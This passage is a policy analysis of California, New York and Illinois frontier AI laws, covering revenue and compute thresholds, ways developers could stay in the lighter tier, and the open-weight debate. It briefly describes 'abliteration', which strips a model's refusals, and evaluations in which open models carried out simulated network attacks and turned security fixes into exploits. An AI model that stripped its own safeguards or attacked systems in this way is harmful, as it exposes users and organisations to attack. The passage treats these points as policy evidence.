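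The cloud provider's stake is the hardest case. A shareholder with 30 percent of the votes cannot normally outvote everyone else. But it may have a veto over the budget or supply all the laboratory's chips, and a court might regard either as control by contract. Three cloud providers with 20 percent each would be further from control unless they voted together. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and Illinois does the same, but SB 53 has no such definition. In New York and Illinois, three investors who acted as a bloc might therefore count as one controlling person.

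The hedge fund figures assume that the manager oversees $10 billion and charges an annual fee of 2 percent of that amount plus a fifth of any gains. Fees would total $600 million if the investments rose by 20 percent ($200 million plus $400 million), but $300 million if they rose by 5 percent ($200 million plus $100 million). The laboratory's safety duties would therefore depend on how the markets did in the previous year. None of the laws defines gross revenue, so a court might also have to decide whether the fund's trading gains count as revenue.

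The affiliate rule can cover start-ups that the revenue test was meant to exempt. If an investment firm controls 12 companies with $45 million in revenue each, their combined revenue is $540 million, and any of them that trains a frontier model has the heavier duties. Most start-ups backed by venture capital avoid this because the venture capital firms own minority stakes.

### Ten months between training and the heavier duties

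A hypothetical independent laboratory earns $200 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027. It finishes training a model with more than 10^26 operations on March 1, 2027, and releases it in April.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| Early 2027, when training starts | The laboratory becomes a smaller frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents |
| April 2027 | It publishes the seven basic facts about its model |
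| Autumn 2027 | Its revenue for the year passes $500 million, which changes nothing yet |
| January 1, 2028 | It becomes a large frontier developer and needs a published safety framework |
| March 31, 2028 | Illinois's annual audit requirement begins to apply |

The heavier duties start ten months after training ends, and some never apply to this model. A large frontier developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The laboratory was still in the lower tier when it released its model, so it doesn't have to publish a summary unless it later substantially modifies the model. The laboratory must explain in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial, so it largely sets that standard itself.

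From January 1 the framework must cover the existing model, and California and New York give the company no extra time to write it. Accountants will not yet have closed the books for December, so a company with revenue very close to $500 million might not know which tier it is in. The Illinois General Assembly gave newly large developers 90 days before the audit requirement applies, but no extra time for the framework.

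The delay can be longer for a company that grows steadily. Suppose a laboratory sells $10 million of services in January 2027 and its monthly sales grow by 15 percent.

- In 2027 it earns about $290 million. By December it is selling $46.5 million a month, or $558 million a year at that rate.
- In 2028 it earns about $1.55 billion. It is still in the lower tier all year, because only its 2027 revenue counts.
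- On January 1, 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer. Its sales in the month before were running at about $3 billion a year.

A test based on the latest twelve months would have put this laboratory above the revenue line at the end of April 2028, eight months earlier. A test that included planned revenue, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger includes planned spending, could have done so at the start of that year. Both tests would make it harder for a company to know its duties in advance, a factor California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the definitions.

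The calendar rule also delays a company's release from the heavier duties. If its revenue falls from $600 million in 2027 to $300 million in 2028, the duties still apply throughout 2028.

### Putting off revenue

A company can stay below the line indefinitely by selling nothing, since money from investors is not revenue. None of the three laws prevents it from using its model to do research or build better models, and then using the results to raise more capital.

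Accounting choices offer less scope for staying below the line. Suppose a customer pays a laboratory $720 million on July 1, 2027 for two years of access. Under normal accounting rules, the laboratory records the revenue as it provides the service: $180 million in 2027, $360 million in 2028 and $180 million in 2029. Without other large customers, it never passes $500 million in a year. If the states counted cash when it arrived, the laboratory would have $720 million for 2027 and be in the heavier tier throughout 2028. The laws do not specify which method applies, but accountants' ordinary use of the word "revenue" favours recording it as the service is provided.

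Turning customers away to stay below the line is rarely worthwhile. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year, the invented figure used earlier, and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, a company would give up at most $10 million in sales to avoid them. Only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $510 million would gain by turning customers away. Moving a few December sales into January costs much less, but those sales then count towards the next year's total.

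### Licensing a model to a larger company

A small laboratory can stay below the revenue line by licensing its model to a larger company that sells access to it. Suppose the laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and licenses it for $300 million a year to a software company with $100 billion in revenue, which earns $2 billion from selling access. The laboratory stays in the lower tier because only the $300 million is its revenue. The software company is not a frontier developer, since it has not trained a frontier model.

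The result also depends on who counts as the seller. If customers pay $600 million through the partner's online store and the partner keeps a quarter, the laboratory records revenue of $600 million if it is the seller, but $450 million if the partner is.

Under the statutory text, this route fails in two situations. If the licence gives the partner enough power over the laboratory to amount to control, the partner's revenue counts. If the partner has already trained its own frontier model, it is probably a large frontier developer, which must publish risk summaries whenever it deploys "a new frontier model". That phrase does not exclude models that someone else trained. The arrangement therefore works best with a partner that has never trained a frontier model.

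### Buying a finished model

A company that buys a laboratory outright becomes its affiliate, so the laboratory moves into the more heavily regulated tier if the combined revenue is high enough. Buying only the model has no such effect. A retailer with $20 billion in revenue could buy the weights and all rights to them for $300 million without becoming a frontier developer, because the definitions depend on who trained the model.

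The seller remains a frontier developer, but its duty to report incidents covers "its frontier models", and it could argue that the model it sold is no longer one of them. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to report an incident involving the model.

The unamended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) transferred the duties to a model's buyer only if the seller kept no rights, so a seller that retained a licence would have remained responsible. The amended law dropped that rule. It requires only large frontier developers to update the register after a sale, so a small laboratory could sell its model without telling the state.

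In California and New York, a company that buys a model and retrains it is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A retailer that adds 10^24 operations to a purchased model would not qualify. Illinois's definition lacks that wording and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which include the compute used in the original run. The Illinois attorney general could therefore argue that the retailer's small addition makes it a frontier developer.

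The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have treated an unaffiliated company that modified a frontier model as a frontier developer if the company met the definition for the modified version. The enacted law omits that provision, which would not have settled whose compute counts anyway.

A large company can also get much of what it wants from a laboratory without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models. After a deal like that, the large company would have no obligations under the state laws for the licensed model unless it was already a large frontier developer or later trained a frontier model itself.

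### French companies with 49 employees

Economists have studied how companies respond to size thresholds in other areas of law. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines French companies with close to 50 employees. At 50 employees, a company must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and share profits with its workers, among other duties.

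The tax data covered about 2.2 million French companies a year from 1995 to 2007, though the main analysis used the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing. The number of companies dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees, and a bulge began at around 46. In a second dataset, based on declarations about individual workers, the drop was less clear, but the estimated cost of the rules was similar.

Garicano and colleagues estimated that cost from departures from the smooth curve along which the number of companies normally falls as size increases. Below the threshold, the number of companies with n employees is roughly proportional to n^−β, where β sets how steeply the curve falls. Well above it, the number is proportional to T × n^−β, with T less than 1. A one-off cost of crossing would create a cluster of companies at 49 employees and a gap just above. A cost for every worker would also lower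 the whole curve beyond the gap, and T measures that drop. They found that the cost per worker was the larger of the two, equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

### American companies below $75 million

The second case is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. One provision requires an outside auditor to vouch for a company's internal financial controls, but it exempts companies whose shares held by outsiders are worth less than $75 million.

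Dharmapala collected this figure, called the public float, from companies' annual filings for 1993 to 2015 and sorted the companies into $1 million bands. He estimated how many companies would have been near $75 million without the rule by fitting a smooth curve to the bands between $50 million and $150 million, leaving out those from $66 million to $83 million.

He found no clustering before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, he found 151 more observations just below the line than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13 percent, and nearly all of the excess came before 2010. Companies that stayed below had reduced their public float by at most about $1.2 million, or 1.6 percent of the threshold. For a $500 million threshold, 1.6 percent would be $8 million.

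Dharmapala concluded that the results cast doubt on claims that the rules were very burdensome. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) also found clustering at several thresholds, but the working-paper version estimated the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median public company's market value.

To estimate what a rule costs from the number of companies clustered just below its threshold, one also needs to know what it costs them to stay small. Ewens and colleagues modeled companies as weighing the cost of the rules against the cost of distorting their finances (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, 2021). Dharmapala considers the cost of avoidance unobservable, so a small cluster could mean either that compliance is cheap or that avoidance is expensive.

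Some American companies avoided the rule by changing whom they counted as affiliates. Dharmapala cites a 2016 study by Feng Gao, which found that companies facing higher compliance costs classified more shares as belonging to affiliates, because those shares do not count towards the public float. An AI company would have an incentive to have fewer affiliates, because the state laws count affiliates' revenue towards the company's total.

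### What carries over to AI companies

Both cases show that some companies will stay small to avoid a legal duty, but AI developers differ from those companies in three relevant ways.

There are too few AI developers for this kind of statistical analysis. Dharmapala needed more than a thousand observations in a narrow range, whereas no known company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned $500 million or less. A regulator would have to examine companies individually, with no smooth curve to compare them with.

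AI developers may also pass the line too quickly to cluster just below it. The owner of a French factory can stay at 49 workers for years, but the laboratory whose sales grew by 15 percent a month went from $290 million one year to $1.55 billion the next, so neither year's total was close to $500 million. A slower-growing company, such as one that sells a specialised model to a single industry, would have more opportunity to stay below the line.

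Most of the cost of a safety framework does not rise with revenue, whereas the cost of the French rules rises with each worker. The heavier duties should therefore give companies that would otherwise finish just above $500 million a reason to stay below it, but give a company with $2 billion little reason to shrink. Illinois also requires an annual audit, which should extend the incentive to companies somewhat further above the line.

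The heavier duties could be expensive even if no AI company ever stays below the revenue line to avoid them, because giving up revenue may cost more.

### Would avoidance be obvious, and would investors allow it?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that attempts to evade their spending test would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier. The same argument applies to a revenue test, and it is convincing for a sham spin-out. If a company with $5 billion in revenue moved its best-known researchers into a separate firm and kept directing their work, journalists and rivals would notice, and a court could find that the company controlled the new firm.

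That argument is less convincing for legal arrangements that need no disguise. Even if everyone knows that a laboratory has no product, the attorney general cannot move it into the heavier tier for that reason. New York's disclosure statements would help officials spot a recent spin-out, because a privately held company must list anyone who owned 5 percent or more of it in the past five years. But a laboratory that considers itself too small to have to file a statement does not file one.

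Investors are a stronger safeguard against deliberate avoidance. If they value a laboratory at 20 times its annual revenue, turning away $10 million in sales to save $5 million on compliance could cut its value by $200 million. Kairong Xiao, one of the economists who studied the securities thresholds, similarly expects companies that go public to cross a threshold when the benefits, such as access to new capital, outweigh the costs, according to Columbia Business School.

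That pressure is weaker at a company whose investors have agreed to wait. A company like Safe Superintelligence does not have to give up anything to stay below the revenue line, because its business plan already keeps it there.

For companies that do sell products, the compute threshold is easier to avoid than the revenue test. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators allow for developers cutting training compute by up to about tenfold by reusing an earlier model. With a tenfold cut, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations could take 3 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. The developer would also spend less on chips, so its investors would have good reason to approve. This would keep a company out of both tiers only if it had never trained a frontier model, since one run above the threshold makes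 it a frontier developer permanently.

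## Whether open-weight release should bring lighter or stricter duties

A laboratory that gives its model away can stay below the revenue threshold without any special arrangement. Anyone can download Developer D's model for free, and if cloud companies earn $1 billion a year by selling access to it, none of that money is D's revenue. The state laws therefore favour some open developers by accident. The EU deliberately reduces duties for open-source models, except systemic-risk models, and in August 2026 the White House exempted American open models from its new testing guidelines.

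A developer loses control of its model's weights when it publishes them, and both sides of the debate argue from this fact. Supporters of lighter duties think a developer should not have to answer for copies it cannot see or change. Supporters of stricter duties reply that release is dangerous because the developer loses control, so the law should require more of the developer before release.

### Access, competition and outside scrutiny

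On July 24, 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies defended open weights in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both mostly sell closed models, while Anthropic had not signed by July 27, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The signatories argue on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and public institutions can adapt an open model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that customers can keep their data on their own machines and that a supplier cannot cut them off. Some signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the many businesses that run these models themselves, and it estimates that open models generate one in every four tokens (Tom's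 Hardware, 2026).

Their safety argument is that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas thousands of researchers can examine an open one. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made the same point about SB 1047 in 2024, adding that regulators could more easily check whether an open model complied with the law. This matters for size exemptions because open weights make up for some of the information that regulators don't collect from developers in the lower tier. California would need Developer B's cooperation to test its closed model, but it could download D's open model and test it the same day. It still couldn't tell from the weights whether D looked for dangerous capabilities before release, or what D found.

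The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. A hospital searching its own software for flaws may prefer a model it can run privately.

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) instead considers who can carry out a legal duty. It argues that obligations should follow "an actor's actual knowledge and control", not that open projects should escape regulation. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 required operating-system providers to ask for users' ages at account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system, come from small teams or volunteers and have no central user accounts. Legislators later excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

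Protecting volunteers is a weaker reason for lighter duties in frontier AI laws, because a volunteer group is unlikely to spend $93 million on a training run. Volunteers are more likely to adapt a model that a company has already trained. Most who do so fall outside the EU's duties under its one-third guideline, and outside the California and New York definitions, although Illinois's wording is less clear.

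### What a developer gives up when it publishes weights

The signatories of the July letter accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, and is particularly concerned about "abliteration", a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

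Studies from 2025 suggest that some safeguards last much longer than others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from models' training data. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what safeguards added after the main training run could withstand. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

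Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. The result supported release, and it also showed that a developer can measure the risk of a modified model before releasing the weights.

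These findings weaken the claim that open-weight safeguards are useless, but they don't show that a developer can protect a much stronger model in the same way. Filtering should work best when dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. Hacking knowledge is harder to separate, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

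If open models are far enough behind, governments and software companies can study a new capability in closed models before anyone can download a model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

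Other estimates put the gap higher. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap on private tests than on public ones.

| Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its weights release | 64 days |
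| Raschka, the same model on December 3 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on the day of its weights release | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Release-day figures show the gap between open and closed models at its smallest, because the gap grows each day until someone publishes a better open model. Public benchmark scores may also overstate how capable open models are if their developers trained them on similar questions. The true gap would be longer still if closed laboratories had reached the same scores months earlier with models they kept private, as they may have.

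The gap between models in a dangerous skill can also be larger than their general scores suggest. In a government evaluation that simulated an attack on a company's network, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. The evaluators still judged K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended business systems by itself, once someone directed it and gave it initial network access.

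A gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models helps only if people use the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users had received the updates. A closed model could have done this earlier, but that gap would be of little benefit to a user who installs updates late.

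### Three legal answers

The EU's answer depends on capability, since its open-source relief ends when a model poses systemic risk.

None of the three American state laws exempts open weights, so whether a developer has lighter or heavier duties depends on its revenue. Nvidia or Amazon would have the heavier duties if it published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while a laboratory with $50 million in revenue could publish the same model with lighter duties.

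The White House chose to exempt open American models from government testing. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework for testing powerful models before release, and officials previewed the framework to companies on August 4. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them for testing, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026). Participation is voluntary, though executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky.

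During the 30-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model and keeps detailed logs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. It did not clearly define "state of the art", and the government had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

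The table applies the three answers to a highly capable model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, assuming that every developer is American and offers the model in the EU.

| Rules | Open weights, $50 million revenue | Open weights, $2 billion revenue | Closed, $2 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California, New York and Illinois | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
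| White House guidelines | Exempt | Exempt | Voluntary testing before release |

The White House exemption is hard to justify on practical grounds, because open developers can test their models before release, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows. Such testing is one of the few safety measures that suit open models well. The developer still has the only copy and can fix or withhold the model, which it can't do once the weights are public.

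A better argument for the exemption is that open models lag behind closed ones. If the best open model is three to six months behind, the government will usually have already tested a closed model with similar abilities. But it will have tested that model with safeguards that its developer can maintain, and would not learn how easily someone could remove the open model's safeguards. The argument would also fail as soon as an American company released an open-weight model that led the field.

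The policy writer Alina Maria Stan complained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the largest companies had read rules that the public could not, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August preview that they were considering whether to extend the framework to open weights.

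The exemption continued an earlier federal policy. In a 2024 report under President Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department found no need to restrict open models at that time (Fortune 2024). Models were far less capable then, so the finding does not settle whether to restrict open models now.

### Duties that assume the developer still has control

Many safety duties are based on closed models, where the developer runs every copy. The next table shows which of these duties a developer of open-weight models could still carry out.

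| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes, and so can outsiders |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes | No purpose, since the weights are public |
| Shut the model down | Yes | Only copies the developer runs |
| Watch for incidents | Yes, in internal use | Only on the developer's own service |
| Fix a flaw | Yes | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |

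SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and this provision, which critics called a "kill switch", caused the most heated dispute. Open-source developers feared they would have to disable copies on other people's computers, which would have made release impossible. Legislators responded by limiting the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

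The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 required large developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill did not require developers to keep that ability. The law firm ZwillGen lists full shutdown among the SB 1047 requirements that SB 53 left out.

Similarly, the July 2025 draft required a large developer to describe how it would monitor for critical safety incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". Its security provisions covered "unreleased" weights, so a developer did not have to secure weights it had already released. The deadline for reporting an incident ran from the day the developer discovered it, so a developer would not break the rule by failing to notice one on another company's servers.

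These changes make the law workable for open developers, but they also reduce what developers must report to California. SB 53's final definition covers four kinds of incident, and two of them rarely fit an open model. Downloading an open model's weights is not theft, because users have permission to access and modify them. A copy running elsewhere is also unlikely to deceive the original developer's monitoring, because the developer does not monitor that copy. Loss of control and catastrophic harm still count, but only once the harm has occurred. Open release therefore brings somewhat lighter duties in practice, although the Act does not list it as a ground for relief.

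Slater's principle supports strict duties before release, when the developer has a great deal of knowledge and control, and lighter duties afterward, when it has little of either. A law that followed the principle would require D to test its model with the safeguards removed, publish the results and wait long enough for someone to check them before releasing the model. It would not require D to monitor every copy.

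### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking data

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own paid service in October 2026, twelve days before it published the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, scored it above every model except Claude Opus 5.5, and that no model due for open release had scored so highly against the frontier before. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had overtaken both models by December.

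Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before release. It also trained a version with that material left in and compared the two on its in-house test of how well a model can exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | 33.3% |
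| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the new model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2-point improvement over K3 it would otherwise have made. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. On these scores it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher than the released version.

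Comparing an open model with what people can already download is a reasonable way to measure the extra risk of one release. But if every company is allowed to release models that come close to the best existing one, the first company to ignore that limit raises it for everyone else.

No American or European law required Moonshot to make these particular cuts. The cuts reduced performance somewhat and gave customers no benefit, so a competitor might not make them. This is an argument for a legal duty, if some government could enforce it.

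### Kimi K3.1 Pro under SB 53 and the EU AI Act

The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With the formula used earlier, the main training run would reach each threshold after this many tokens:

- EU threshold: 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 16 trillion
- California's threshold: 10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 160 trillion

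Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many, the main run took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which is more than twice the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of California's. Reinforcement learning also counts, and Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot used substantially more of it than for K3. The model would have passed California's threshold of 10^26 only if reinforcement learning used more than three times as much compute as the main run.

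On this estimate, Moonshot has no duties under SB 53. If reinforcement learning pushed the total over the threshold, Moonshot's revenue would determine whether it had the lighter or the heavier duties.

The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk whatever its licence, so Moonshot would have the full set of duties there. Filtering the training data would be one way to reduce that risk, and the AI Office would want to see evidence like Moonshot's comparison of the two versions.

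American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. If they are right, much of the computation behind K3's abilities ran on Anthropic's chips, and neither law would clearly count it.

### Enforcing the law after people have downloaded the weights

The Commission's power to fine Moonshot or order it to withdraw the model matters if the company wants to keep selling its hosted service to Europeans. If Moonshot has no European assets and decides to leave, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine, and a withdrawal order would not remove the copies people already had.

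Moonshot could also change its licence to exclude the EU, as Meta did with the multimodal Llama 4 models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that built the model into a product for the European market would then count as the model's provider. The duties would pass to a business the Commission can reach, but probably one that had no part in the training and could not describe it.

California has fewer options. Even if Moonshot were a large frontier developer, the attorney general would face the same difficulties as with any foreign company, though Moonshot's sales to Californians would help show that state law applied. A Californian company that only hosted the model would usually have no duties under SB 53, which places them on developers.

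The federal government has instead considered measures that apply to American companies. According to Axios, one is an order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed placing developers on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. These measures could keep Kimi out of most American businesses, but they would not affect a criminal with a private copy.

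Only the Chinese government has direct power over Moonshot before the company publishes a model. InternetUA reports that in October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malicious software, and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. If those controls covered model weights, the government might make Moonshot's filtering a condition of release. An agreement between governments on testing before release would therefore do more about Chinese open models than a lower threshold in California would.

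Foreign releases also give American open developers their best argument against stricter duties. If D had to withhold its model while anyone could download an equally dangerous one from Moonshot, D would lose its business without anyone being safer. The argument fails for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already available, because releasing it would give attackers new capabilities.

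### Findings that would move each side

A retraining test on K3.1 Pro would show how easily outsiders could restore the missing 9.5 points. If they needed little further training, Moonshot's filtering would offer little protection, and regulators would have reason to judge open models by what they can do after modification. If even large amounts of training failed to restore the points, developers would have a safeguard that survives release. People who now want stricter duties could then accept a rule that required such filtering and imposed no other duties on open developers.

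Supporters of lighter duties should change their minds if investigators traced serious attacks to open models with their safeguards removed and found that the attackers could not have done the same with closed models or ordinary tools. The simulated attacks on company networks show that the capability exists, but they don't show how often criminals choose open models or how much they gain from using them.

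Evidence about defenders could change minds on either side. If a year of records showed that hospitals and small businesses used open models to find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploited them, restricting release would leave those organisations worse off. If the records instead showed that most of them took longer to install a fix than it takes to turn that fix into an attack with an open model, a lag of 64 days would be too short to protect them, and the case for withholding the most capable weights would be much stronger.
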